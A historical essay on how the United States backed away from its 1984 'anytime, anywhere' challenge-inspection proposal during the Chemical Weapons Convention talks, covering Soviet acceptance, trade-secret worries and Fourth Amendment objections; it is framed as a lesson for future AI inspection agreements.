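# How the United States retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what it means for AI agreements

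## Why a chemical weapons ban needed inspections of undeclared sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Under its challenge inspection provision, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand that international inspectors visit a site on the other's territory, even one that the other state has never declared. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984, in a form popularly called "anytime, anywhere". In July 1991, after the Soviet Union had accepted the principle, the United States proposed much weaker rules to protect its own secrets. The final treaty adopted managed access, which lets the inspected state hide unrelated secrets but still requires it to show that it complies.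 This history bears on whether the United States and China could agree to inspect each other's AI facilities.

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, including over 100,000 deaths, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute fact sheet, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons but lets states make and keep them, and has no means of checking compliance. About 40 states joined with reservations, most of them keeping the right to retaliate with gas (Bernauer, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1990). The large powers kept stockpiling. By their own public statements, the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent at the end of the Cold War and the United States held 29,000 (Kenyon, *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*).

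A ban on possessing chemical weapons is much harder to check than a ban on using them, because shells stored in a depot don't leave the evidence that an attack does. During the Iran-Iraq war, the UN Secretary-General could report in March 1984 that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used because there were victims and contaminated ground to examine.

### Why the weapons are hard to find

A chemical shell looks like a high-explosive one from the outside. *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*, a 1993 paper by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that 100 tons of nerve agent, enough to matter in many conflicts, would fit into a dozen trailer-trucks. A government could store that much in railcars or in an inconspicuous building. It wouldn't need a big factory either, because a pilot plant making 10 tons a year could produce that much in a decade, provided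 its operators distilled the agent well enough to stop it from decaying in storage.

Factories raise the same difficulty. The analysts knew of no external feature that distinguishes a plant capable of making chemical agents from an ordinary chemical plant, and they estimated that ordinary chemical plants are about a hundred times as numerous as nuclear weapon facilities. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Pesticide plants usually lack the equipment and safety systems needed to make nerve agent, but converting one takes only weeks or months.

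Many of the chemicals are also "dual-use", with both civilian and military applications. The standard example is thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink and textile dyes. A single reaction with hydrochloric acid turns it into mustard gas, and a competent chemist could do this in a basement. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that inspectors could catch a diversion by comparing what goes into a factory with what comes out. Such a calculation is accurate only to within 2 or 3 percent, and at a large plant that margin can hide a militarily useful amount. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, studied this method for thiodiglycol between 1989 and 1991 and concluded that tracking even this one substance would be extremely difficult and costly.

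Reconnaissance satellites can help find only some chemical weapons plants. Analysts can look for an isolated plant with electrified fences and air-defence batteries, buildings set unusually far apart, dead vegetation, or a yard without the steel drums normally used to ship commercial products. These signs would have worked well against Iraq but would have failed against a country that put its production line underground or inside a large commercial complex. Only the two superpowers had adequate satellites, and Bernauer records the political objection that every other country would have depended on whatever Washington and Moscow were willing to share.

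Inspectors on site can do far better. Making mustard gas and nerve agents leaves residues that persist for weeks, sometimes for years, and laboratory instruments can detect them at a few parts per trillion. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore judged that a state probably has only a limited ability to hide illegal production at a known facility. False alarms are possible, so a chemical trace would be one piece of evidence among several. But inspectors have to know about the facility and be able to get inside it.

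### Routine inspection and challenge inspection

In *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989), the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson described how negotiators had come to divide verification into two parts. In the easier part, each government declares its weapons and weapons plants, and international inspectors check the declaration on site and then watch the weapons and plants being destroyed. The harder part is making sure that the declaration left nothing out and that nobody starts production again afterwards.

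A routine inspection is a regular inspection of a facility that a state has declared. Under the final treaty, routine inspections cover weapons depots, destruction plants, and commercial factories that handle chemicals of concern. The number of factory visits is modest, and Kenyon notes that for the lower-risk categories it cannot exceed 20 a year in any one country.

More visits would not solve the main problem, because routine inspectors go only to sites the government has declared. A state that wanted a secret reserve would leave the bunker off its list. Inspectors could then correctly confirm for years that everything on the list was in order without ever visiting the bunker.

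The ban therefore needed challenge inspections, in which one treaty party demands the inspection of a site, declared or not, because it suspects another party of a violation. SIPRI describes them as a safety net in case the routine system fails. Routine and challenge inspections are meant to work together. If inspectors already visit a commercial plant regularly, a government has little reason to "waste" a challenge on it, as the Office of Technology Assessment put it, and can save the challenge for places that routine inspectors would not see.

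A challenge inspection depends on someone first having grounds to suspect a particular site. Those grounds usually come from intelligence, such as odd purchases abroad, a satellite picture or a defector's account. In October 1992, the Russian military chemist Vil Mirzayanov told the press that a state institute in Moscow had developed a new and more powerful nerve agent, which satellites could hardly have revealed. But an informant's report proves little to other governments, and the accusing government may be unwilling to publish what it knows because that could expose its sources. An international team that enters the site can collect its own evidence.

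When Vice President George Bush presented the American proposal in Geneva in April 1984, he put more emphasis on deterrence. If inspectors may turn up at any hiding place, a state knows that it runs a greater risk by cheating. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he told delegates that undeclared sites were the most formidable challenge they faced, and that states could meet it only by accepting a new degree of openness.

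### The reciprocity problem

Any inspection right that a state wants over a rival also applies to its own sites. This is the reciprocity problem. If the United States wants inspectors to enter a suspicious Soviet bunker, it has to accept that the Soviet Union can send them to an American bunker, which may contain something secret but legal. Multinational inspection teams can also include nationals of a country's adversaries.

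Some arms treaties avoid the problem by treating members differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to accept inspections unless they are recognised nuclear powers. The United States is therefore exempt, although it has volunteered some civilian plants for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives all members the same rights and duties.

In his 1984 speech, Bush acknowledged that openness would burden every state, including the United States, and said his government was willing to accept that burden. The Office of Technology Assessment was much more worried about foreign spies learning national security secrets, especially during challenge inspections of military and intelligence facilities, than about the trade secrets of chemical companies, which American negotiators often discussed in public.

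Even routine inspections could raise the same concern, and in one case industry was more willing than the US government to accept them. In June 1991 the American chemical industry's main trade association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of all chemical plants able to make chemical agents or their ingredients. The government liked the idea at first. It then realised that such a broad definition would also cover some highly sensitive military facilities where treaty-controlled chemicals were present, and its negotiators narrowed it.

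### The Geneva talks up to 1983

The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that began in 1962 as a committee of eighteen nations and took its present name in 1984. It had 40 members in 1989 and 39 around 1991. Bernauer lists ten Western states, eight Socialist states, a "Group of 21" neutral and non-aligned countries, and China, which belonged to no group. The Conference normally met for about six months of the year and decided by consensus, so any one member could block a decision. The United States did this when most delegations wanted to delete a phrase in the negotiators' mandate that barred final drafting of the treaty. It gave no public reason for objecting, and the phrase was still there in 1989.

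The delegates kept a shared draft treaty, the "rolling text", and updated it at the end of each session. Wording that everybody accepted was entered without brackets. Disputed wording, including rival versions of the same clause, could be entered in square brackets, and delegates recorded reservations in footnotes. None of the text was binding. Kenyon dates the first rolling text to the end of the 1983 session, and Bernauer dates its basic structure to 1984, when the delegates adopted one based on that year's American draft. The rolling text let them preserve partial agreements while leaving the hard questions, of which verification was the hardest, in brackets.

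In 1968, negotiators in these talks initially treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject. They later separated them because a biological treaty looked easier, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contained no inspections. Britain and the United States argued that biological weapons had so little military value that a hidden violation would bring no great advantage. Bernauer treats this reasoning with some scepticism, since armed forces also had an interest in keeping their chemical weapons. Western governments insisted that a chemical treaty must have mandatory on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union and its allies called a cover for spying. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft relied on consultation and complaints to the UN Security Council. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1978) records that the Soviet negotiator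 in bilateral talks that year maintained that a state could refuse an inspection without harming the treaty if it gave a convincing explanation.

The Soviet Union shifted its position slightly in July 1982. Its *Basic provisions of a convention on the prohibition of the development, production* (1982) accepted systematic international inspection of the destruction of declared stockpiles and of the single declared plant where each state could make small amounts of the most toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as research. However, a state that received a request based on suspicion could still "treat the request favourably or decide otherwise". The CIA's *Soviet Approach to CW/BW Arms Control* (1982) dismissed the new proposals as only marginally more forthcoming. That paper is hostile to the Soviet Union throughout, but the Soviet text supports it on this point. In November 1983 the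 United States held a workshop on verification at Tooele, Utah, for diplomats from the Geneva talks. Fifty diplomats from 30 countries attended, but the Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, declined the invitation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*. At the end of 1983, the Soviet Union still would not promise to admit inspectors to a site merely because another state suspected a violation there.

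### Main steps, 1984 to 1997

- April 1984: Bush presents an American draft treaty in Geneva with short-notice challenge inspections.
- August 1987: The Soviet Union accepts mandatory challenge inspection.
- June 1990: Bush, by now president, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.
- July 1991: The United States, with Britain, Japan and Australia, proposes much weaker rules for challenge inspection.
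- 3 September 1992: The Conference on Disarmament sends the finished text to the United Nations.
- 13 January 1993: The treaty opens for signature in Paris, and 130 states sign within three days.
- 31 October 1996: Hungary becomes the 65th state to ratify, which starts a 180-day countdown.
- 25 April 1997: The United States ratifies after a long fight in the Senate.
- 29 April 1997: The treaty enters into force with 87 ratifications. Russia's follows in November.

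## The American proposal of 1984

Vice President Bush brought a complete draft treaty to Geneva on 18 April 1984, and it became Conference document CD/500. It banned the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of chemical weapons. Whether an activity was lawful depended mainly on its purpose. Bush told the delegates that the draft closely followed the "detailed views" that the United States (1983) had submitted fourteen months earlier, and that it took in ideas from other delegations. He presented the "open invitation", his name for challenge inspection at short notice, as entirely new.

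He led up to it by listing what a government would need to know before it could trust such a ban, according to the Conference on Disarmament record. It would need to know that the other parties had destroyed all their declared stocks and factories, and that they had no undeclared ones. Negotiators already had proposals for verifying the destruction. In February the Soviet Union had said it would consider letting inspectors stay permanently at the places where states destroyed their stocks, and the American draft added continuous monitoring and periodic inspection of the factories. The open invitation was meant to deal with undeclared stocks and factories.

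### The terms

Bush said the United States was willing to join other parties in a mutual obligation to open "all of its military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to international inspection on short notice. He didn't say in the speech how short the notice would be.

A few months later, Soviet critics described the terms in a booklet, *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, now online at the Marxists Internet Archive. By their account, a state would automatically have to grant "unhindered" access within 24 hours of the first request, at any time, and nobody would have to give a reason for the request. The booklet is propaganda, written to make the American terms look outrageous, so its adjectives carry little weight, but an American officer described the substance similarly. Covington (1991) wrote in *A Chemical Weapons Treaty* that the 1984 draft referred to unimpeded access to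 any location or facility that a state's government controlled. Colonel James Covington was then the senior chemical officer on the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the American armed forces, and he ran its branch for the chemical weapons negotiations.

According to Covington, the shared draft as it stood in 1991, which had grown out of the American text, allowed any party to call for an international team to investigate any area on another party's territory.

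The American proposal broke most sharply with the Soviet position by barring governments from refusing an inspection at any site covered by the pledge. Moscow's 1982 text had allowed a state to turn down a request.

Smithson, in the 1999 essay *Still Rudderless*, called the proposal revolutionary and wrote that it shocked other governments. In 1984, the United States and the Soviet Union had never carried out even a routine inspection of each other's weapons sites. They began such inspections in mid-1988, under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

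### How far the slogan fits

Smithson summed up the 1984 draft as "any time, any place, no-right-of-refusal" inspection, and many people remember it that way. Covington objected that the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" had become attached to the American position although it went "well beyond the original U.S. intent". He wrote that the United States had consistently opposed inspections that ignored national security, trade secrets or legal rights.

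Covington was right about "anywhere", because the pledge covered government sites but not privately owned factories or warehouses, unless the government controlled them. He is much less convincing on the rest. The pledge offered automatic, unhindered access within 24 hours to every site it covered, including all military ones, which is close to "any time, with no right of refusal". A long-standing American concern for national security secrets is also hard to reconcile with Bush's speech, in which he offered to open those sites and said that doing so would have drawbacks for the United States. Covington was writing in 1991, when Washington had just proposed much weaker rules and France and Germany were criticizing it for doing so. An officer in his position had an obvious interest in showing that the new policy was not a retreat.

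People later misremembered the 1984 offer in other ways too. In Geneva that year, Bush called the open invitation "an entirely new concept" for overcoming the great obstacle to a ban. In April 1997, during the Senate's debate on ratification, a group of law professors and other lawyers wrote to Senator Joseph Biden that Bush had said this about the finished treaty, which doesn't contain the open invitation. Their letter is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

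### Why Moscow called the offer unequal

The limit to government property looked very different to Moscow, because the Soviet state owned the country's industry. Inspectors could have entered a Soviet fertiliser works within a day, but not a similar privately owned works in Louisiana.

Reporters noticed this at once. At a press conference in Washington on 19 April, the day after the speech, one asked a State Department spokesman whether the rule would cover every facility in the Soviet Union but not the factories of the Olin Mathieson chemical corporation, and whether that was unequal. According to the Marxists Internet Archive booklet, the spokesman gave no coherent answer. The Soviet writers added that the rule would also burden non-aligned and Western countries more heavily if they had nationalised part of their industry.

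They tied this to an older dispute about what chemical companies could make. The Soviet side wanted each country to produce the most toxic chemicals only at a single specialised plant, in small amounts and for permitted purposes. On the day of Bush's speech, the ambassador of Mongolia, a Soviet ally, gave the limit as one tonne a year. He complained that Western governments accepted such a limit only for chemicals used in protection against gas, and wanted none on production for other peaceful purposes. Together, the two American positions would have let private companies make highly toxic substances in any quantity at places the open invitation didn't cover.

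That is a fair objection, given how quickly a company could convert a pesticide plant. But the booklet overstates it by claiming that the American draft would exempt private facilities from control. A few lines earlier, it criticizes the same draft for providing for regular international visits to chemical plants, including those doing purely peaceful work. A private American plant would therefore have escaped short-notice challenge inspection but could still have faced routine inspection if it handled the relevant chemicals.

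The limit may also have had an innocent reason. The US government can't simply promise inspectors access to buildings it doesn't own. When the Senate took up the treaty in 1997, the Clinton administration agreed that it would need a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site if the owner objected. American lawyers could have seen the same difficulty in 1984, though this is an inference, since Bush gave no reason for the limit in his speech.

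Washington dropped the limit within seven years of Bush's speech. Covington wrote in 1991 that challenge inspection would extend to all facilities, "military and civilian, declared and undeclared", and that under the latest American proposal a state could direct a challenge at any place. The change removed the grounds for the Soviet complaint about ownership, but it also brought American companies, with their trade secrets and constitutional rights, into a system first proposed for government property.

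### The price Bush admitted

The inequality only partly favoured the United States. The country kept its most sensitive secrets largely on military or government property, such as air bases, weapons laboratories and intelligence headquarters, all of which the pledge covered. The word "controlled" could also have caused arguments over private firms doing secret work for the Pentagon.

Bush admitted to the delegates that openness of this kind "would come at a price". He said that his government did not make the pledge lightly, but that an effective ban was worth it. Towards the end he remarked, in a more personal tone, that the proposal went far beyond what the United States would have done a few years earlier. He did not say which secrets might be at risk, or how the managers of a secret site would protect them when inspectors arrived.

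The Soviet writers made the same point about their own side. They complained that the American system would take inspectors into depots that held other kinds of weapons and into plants that made rocket propellants or explosives, exposing military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. American officials made much the same argument in 1991.

### The first replies in Geneva

The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, spoke straight after Bush. The Soviet Union had walked out of two sets of nuclear arms talks five months earlier over the arrival of new American missiles in Western Europe, and Bush had used part of his speech to invite it back. Issraelyan spent most of his time on nuclear weapons. He said of the American draft only that his delegation would study it, as it studied every document.

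Issraelyan did set out a general view of verification, which left little room for an open invitation. He argued that no universal system of control was possible and that each method had to be linked to a specific activity that the treaty banned or allowed. The American proposal instead opened a site because of who owned or controlled it, whatever went on inside. Issraelyan also listed "challenge" inspections among the methods that the Soviet Union supported, but the two governments were by now using the term for different things. He added that Washington and London were using verification as an excuse to block talks on a nuclear test ban, which suggests that he was inclined to distrust the new proposal.

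Mongolia's ambassador was blunter and spoke of "unrealistic demands" by the United States. He said the Pentagon was asking Congress to pay for binary weapons, a newer type of munition that keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until it is fired. He added that the Pentagon planned to raise its stockpile from 3 million to 5 million munitions at a cost of up to 10 billion dollars.

Australia, an American ally, warmly welcomed the draft. Ambassador Richard Butler called it courageous and saw much in common between it and the Soviet text of 1982. He found it particularly valuable for showing the standard of verification that a ban would need. But he noted that governments disagreed about how to reach that standard, and he did not endorse the open invitation itself. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, which belonged to neither bloc, promised to consider the "frequently heralded" draft carefully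 and moved on to other subjects.

The Soviet tone soon hardened. By the time of the booklet, the Soviets were calling the American terms "obviously unacceptable" and rejecting them as a basis for negotiation.

### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Some people believed from the start that the proposal was a trap. Bush complained in the speech that critics had called the draft a political manoeuvre before they had seen it.

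In the Soviet version of the charge, the Reagan administration needed to look willing to negotiate because 1984 was an election year and the nuclear talks had collapsed. It also wanted money from Congress for binary weapons, and if it offered terms that Moscow was bound to reject, it could tell Congress that new weapons were the only course left. Other evidence supports parts of this account. García Robles's remark about the heralded draft fits the Soviet claim that months of publicity came before it. Bush also told the Conference that the United States was preparing for the possibility that it would have to produce modern chemical weapons if there was no ban. But a government that sincerely wanted a treaty might have done the same, since the prospect of new American weapons gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The booklet shows what Soviet officials wanted readers to believe about American motives,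 but its writers had no inside knowledge of how Washington had reached its decision.

Suspicion on the American side centres on Richard Perle, who was assistant secretary of defense for international security policy and the administration's best-known opponent of arms control. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Wages Behind-the-Scenes Crusade Against Kremlin* quoted an unnamed former colleague, who said Perle made demands "so radical that they have no chance of being accepted" and then treated the Soviet refusal as proof that Moscow had never been serious. The open invitation closely fits this description, but the colleague was talking about arms control in general. The profile's examples concern nuclear missiles, missile defence and computer exports, and it does not mention chemical weapons. It shows that Perle had influence and, according to one hostile, anonymous source, regularly used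 this tactic. It is not evidence that he devised this proposal or that the officials who did expected it to fail.

Perle's own testimony at the 1997 Senate hearing doesn't explain why the administration had asked for such strong inspections. He said briefly that the United States had decided to propose a treaty and had put a draft together. He then attacked the finished treaty, complaining that negotiators had spent ten years in Geneva with "almost no adult supervision" and had come home with clauses on sharing protective equipment that were not in the original draft.

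Douglas Feith, whose job at the Pentagon under Reagan included the chemical weapons talks, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that negotiators had "watered down" challenge inspection until it was useless even for embarrassing a cheat. He sounds as if he had wanted the strong version, but in the same testimony he argued that chemical weapons are so easy to make and hide that no degree of confidence in a ban is possible. If he already thought so in the 1980s, he can't have expected the open invitation to produce a treaty worth signing. Both he and Perle were speaking thirteen years after the proposal, and both were urging the Senate to reject the treaty.

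Some evidence suggests that the United States was serious. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, recalled at the same hearing that the draft his administration supported gave the permanent members of the Security Council guaranteed seats on the council that would run the treaty, so someone had thought about how to protect American interests once the ban was in force. Bush told the Conference that his government did not insist on every detail of its text, which a negotiator who wanted a quick refusal would not normally say. He also publicly committed the United States to a burden that others could later hold it to. The proposal could still have been a bluff, because a careful draft and a generous speech carry little risk while the other side is refusing.

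On this evidence, the charge that the proposal was a deliberate trap is plausible but unproven. It rests mainly on an adversary's pamphlet and an anonymous remark about other negotiations, while the main evidence that the offer was sincere is what Bush said in public. The later American retreat doesn't settle the question, since a government can mean an offer and still regret it. Reagan's officials may have disagreed. Those who wanted a treaty and those who wanted a Soviet refusal could support the same text, and they didn't have to resolve their differences until Moscow accepted mandatory challenge inspection in 1987.

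## Soviet acceptance and American second thoughts, 1986 to mid-1991

Moscow gradually gave up its right to refuse inspections over about nineteen months. Bernauer traces the change from January 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev offered to declare the locations of Soviet chemical weapons plants once a treaty was in force. In February 1987 Soviet negotiators made the same offer for stockpiles and agreed to let inspectors visit them. They also accepted mandatory challenge inspection at declared sites and after any suspected use of chemical weapons. In March the Soviet government admitted for the first time that it had such weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them.

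The remaining dispute was over undeclared sites, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave way on it in Geneva on 6 August 1987. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987), the French record of the meeting, he had instructions to announce that his delegation would now seek a legally binding requirement for challenge inspections, with no right of refusal. He suggested an extra session that year to finish most of the treaty, and he invited the negotiators to see Soviet chemical munitions at the Shikhany military site. About 130 representatives of 51 states went in October, although some critics doubted that the Soviets had shown them every type of weapon.

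An earlier British proposal had made the step easier. It let a challenged state offer an alternative to full access, such as letting inspectors watch the building from outside or take samples around it. But at the Conference's next plenary meeting the Soviet Union went further and accepted the American terms, which Bernauer describes as inspection anywhere within 48 hours, with no right to refuse or offer alternatives. The Soviet booklet of 1984 had given the notice as 24 hours. The two periods may end at different moments, but either would have left a state very little time to clear out a bunker.

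Bernauer attributes the change mainly to political changes inside the Soviet bloc. Shevardnadze presented it as an example of the "new thinking", but he also used it to criticise the United States. He said that the only people who could now obstruct a treaty were those who drafted it with the left hand while filling binary munitions with the right, referring to the American production programme. He also offered to open warehouses, factories, laboratories and test centres to inspectors if governments agreed to ban strike weapons in space. He wanted the same rules for everybody, so the Soviet Union was now itself demanding openness, including about the research behind Reagan's missile defence programme, where Washington had a good deal to hide.

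Until Moscow conceded in August 1987, officials in Washington could promise to open every military base in the country without planning for a single visit, or deciding who would meet inspectors at a weapons laboratory and which rooms they would see. The concession made such visits a real prospect. That December, the Federation of American Scientists was already describing inspection within 48 hours, without right of refusal, as part of the coming ban. A spokesman for the American delegation said only that it was studying the Soviet offer with interest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* (1987). Some American allies had also found the 1984 proposal too intrusive, as Meselson recalled, so the Soviet refusal had spared them from such inspections as well.

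### A delegation without instructions

George Bush, who had presented the open invitation as vice president, became president in January 1989 and often declared his commitment to a ban. His administration then began a long review of challenge inspection. Johan Molander, the deputy head of the Swedish delegation in Geneva, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990) that the United States stated no firm view on the subject throughout the 1990 session because its delegates had no instructions allowing them to.

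The timing was bad because the other delegations had finally begun to write the rules. That spring the chairman of the chemical weapons committee, Ambassador Hyltenius of Sweden, gave them a complete draft of the treaty's article on challenge inspection. His text let a worried government begin with private consultations, move on to a formal request for clarification, and end with an inspection anywhere, without delay and without a right of refusal. At certain sites, under narrow criteria, the inspected state could propose other ways of showing that it complied. Hyltenius also softened the vocabulary, changing "challenge inspection" to "inspection on request" and "suspicion" to "concern about compliance".

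By Molander's account, this went better than anyone had expected. The non-aligned countries accepted mandatory inspections provided that the treaty's own organisation ran them, rather than the accusing state. A British minister, confident because of the country's own trials, told the Conference that a challenge inspection could enter any site in the United Kingdom. France and the Soviet Union, both nuclear powers, seemed to agree. Of the large countries, China and the United States held back.

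China proposed limiting inspections to places "relevant" to the treaty and having a political body of member states examine each request before inspectors set out. Molander thought this would wreck the system, because the debate would give the accused state time to empty the site. He also thought that members would vote on politics, since they would have no independent information about whether the site was relevant, and that unpopular countries would fare worse than powerful ones. No other delegation supported the substance of the proposal. Molander suspected that China had taken the American silence for tacit support.

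The Americans told other delegates that the review was continuing and that they couldn't look at challenge inspection separately from similar rights in other arms control agreements. They were probably worried about precedent. The United States was also negotiating over strategic missiles and over conventional forces in Europe, and the other side could ask in one set of talks for whatever the United States had granted in another. As the session went on, Western delegates began to fear that the review was moving towards a right of refusal, and many of them took the British minister's speech as a message to Washington. Molander wrote that the United States, which had proposed challenge inspection in 1984, seemed to be "coming round to not taking yes for an answer".

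Molander wasn't a neutral observer, since his own ambassador had written the draft that China and the United States were delaying. His impatience shows, but he was right about the direction of American policy, as the proposal of July 1991 confirmed seven months after he wrote.

A second dispute, over whether the United States could keep some of its chemical weapons, made the delay worse. In the autumn of 1989 the United States announced that it would keep 2 percent of its stockpile until it was satisfied that every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. It also wanted to keep producing binary weapons up to that level, but later dropped this demand. In June 1990 it persuaded the Soviet Union to back a version in which a conference of the parties would decide, in the treaty's eighth year, whether to destroy the last stocks. Any state that had declared chemical weapons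 by the end of 1991 would have a veto, and so far only the two superpowers had declared any. Molander records an "indignant outcry" from the non-aligned states and "sullen, silent despair" among most American allies. He thought this led to China's attack on challenge inspection, because the major powers no longer looked serious about a complete ban.

The United States also had too few people who knew the subject. Its delegation in Geneva was large, but only a few members could contribute much to such a technical negotiation, and the few qualified officials in Washington were overloaded. The teams that negotiated on nuclear and conventional weapons were much stronger. The shortage may have slowed the review, but it doesn't explain why the review moved towards weaker inspections.

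Bush continued to call for a treaty, and on 16 November 1990 he signed an executive order that made the early completion of a verifiable chemical weapons treaty "a top priority" of American foreign policy. His delegation still had no position on the hardest part of verification. In August, American and Soviet officials had reached a preliminary agreement on how to conduct two trial challenge inspections between their countries. This is consistent with Bush wanting the treaty while his departments disagreed about what to risk for it, but no record of the internal argument is available to confirm that.

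In May 1991 the administration offered a package of concessions and proposed that the Geneva talks run continuously to settle the major issues by the end of the year. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* (1991) observed that the United States was partly removing obstacles it had created. Elisa Harris, a chemical weapons specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that challenge inspection was now the main issue left. The administration had little room to keep delaying its position on it.

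### Trade secrets

One journalist, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, warned that the draft treaty meant inspectors "nosing around government labs and private businesses on an unprecedented scale". Public discussion in the 1980s was mostly about the businesses. Bernauer, who finished his study in December 1989, found that Western governments stressed the risk of losing confidential commercial information and that delegates mentioned military secrets only "occasionally".

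The commercial worry is that inspections could expose trade secrets. A company may sell a chemical worldwide while keeping its production method secret, including the catalyst, the temperatures and the order of the steps. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. A trained chemist from a country with competing firms could learn some of this by walking through a plant or reading its production records.

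Even so, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 percent of American chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the treaty on 12 October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's speech. It attached conditions, asking the government to press for rules that would protect confidential business information and opposing any expansion of the planned checks on whether factories were secretly making weapons, because it thought that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and most offered to help write the inspection procedures. In September 1989 the world's chemical industry expressed joint support for a ban at a conference in Canberra.

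Bernauer calls this a hard choice for the companies, because they would have to pay for extra reporting and risk losing secrets. They had largely ignored the talks until about 1987, when a treaty suddenly looked likely. From then on they met the negotiators regularly. Molander counts industry, along with Congress and Gorbachev, among those whose pressure led the Bush administration to abandon the binary weapons programme.

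The association's conditions were chiefly about routine inspection, which would affect its members far more often than a challenge would. The draft required detailed accounting, of the kind nuclear inspectors use, at factories that made, processed or consumed certain chemicals above a threshold. Molander estimated that there would be about 1,000 such plants worldwide and that agreeing on local arrangements would take 50 to 100 working days of inspectors' time at each, or 50,000 to 100,000 working days in the treaty's first six months. Far more plants could have made the same chemicals but would have escaped attention. This lopsided burden may help explain why the industry had changed its mind about expansion by June 1991, when it proposed random inspections.

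The danger to trade secrets was real but not very large. In its 1993 study of the industry, the Office of Technology Assessment found that this was still companies' main worry about inspections, but judged that inspections might add only marginally to the threat, because a competitor who wanted to steal a process had many other ways to do so. Companies could cover sensitive equipment and agree on the scope of a visit in advance. Smaller firms would find the paperwork harder, and defence contractors would have to weigh the cost of preparing for a challenge inspection against the low probability of receiving one.

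Trade secrets therefore seem to have played little part in the reversal. The largest trade association had endorsed a treaty when the draft included challenge inspections that could not be refused, and by 1991 it was asking for wider routine inspection than the government would accept. The chemical companies had not made weaker challenge inspection a condition of their support. But trade secrets were a convenient subject for diplomats, because a government can discuss them in public without revealing anything.

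### Searches without a warrant

The legal objection arose separately, from studies of the treaty's constitutional implications. In April 1990 a contractor delivered one to the arms control office of the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In February 1991 the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, began a longer one. It appeared as Stockton (1992), *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, written with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman.

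The inspections could conflict with two amendments to the Constitution, which a treaty can't override. The Fourth protects people from unreasonable searches and usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge. The Fifth protects people from having to give evidence against themselves and obliges the government to pay for private property it takes. The inspectors would work for an international organisation, but the study treated their inspections as acts of the United States. An American company could therefore sue, and a court might have to rule against the treaty.

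The seriousness of the Fourth Amendment problem depended on who owned the site. Government sites raised no problem, because the Constitution doesn't protect the federal government from searches. The government could probably require its contractors and licensees to give up their Fourth Amendment rights as a condition of the contract or licence, and the study recommended that it do so wherever their work involved national security.

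For private plants that handled the more dangerous listed chemicals, the authors relied on an exception for heavily regulated industries. Congress can let officials inspect such businesses without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in the inspections and needs to conduct them that way. The law must also give owners fair notice of what to expect, as an adequate substitute for a warrant. The draft treaty didn't give enough notice, because it didn't fix how often routine inspectors would come. The authors wanted the negotiators to specify the frequency and to limit which documents inspectors could read.

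Challenge inspections were harder to reconcile with the Constitution. They begin with a suspicion of wrongdoing, which is when the Fourth Amendment protects people most strongly. They could also reach a private building whose owner had never handled a listed chemical. If the government needed a warrant and a judge refused it, the United States would break the treaty. Stockton's study solved this for undeclared sites by relying on the American position in 1991, which allowed a state to refuse an inspection that conflicted with its legal obligations. Congress could then require a warrant without a judge's refusal putting the country in breach. The warrant would need only "administrative probable cause", which is easier to show than the probable cause police need in a criminal case, the standard the Senate insisted on in 1997.

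Detaining people or searching vehicles at the edge of a site, which inspectors might want to do to stop anyone from smuggling out evidence, also posed smaller problems. The study recommended keeping any detention as short as possible and exempting private cars from searches.

The Fifth Amendment questions were easier. The draft required each state to pass criminal laws against violations, so a plant manager who had to answer questions during an inspection might be supplying evidence for a later prosecution. Congress could deal with that by granting "use immunity", which stops prosecutors from using compelled testimony against the person who gave it. A company that lost a trade secret could argue that the government had taken its property, and Congress could set up an office to pay such claims. Under the paper's proposal, companies could seek compensation afterwards, but courts could not stop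 an inspection.

These objections were well founded, and they had become serious once negotiators extended challenge inspection beyond the government property covered by the 1984 offer. The study concluded that new legislation could settle most of them and that changes to the treaty text could deal with others.

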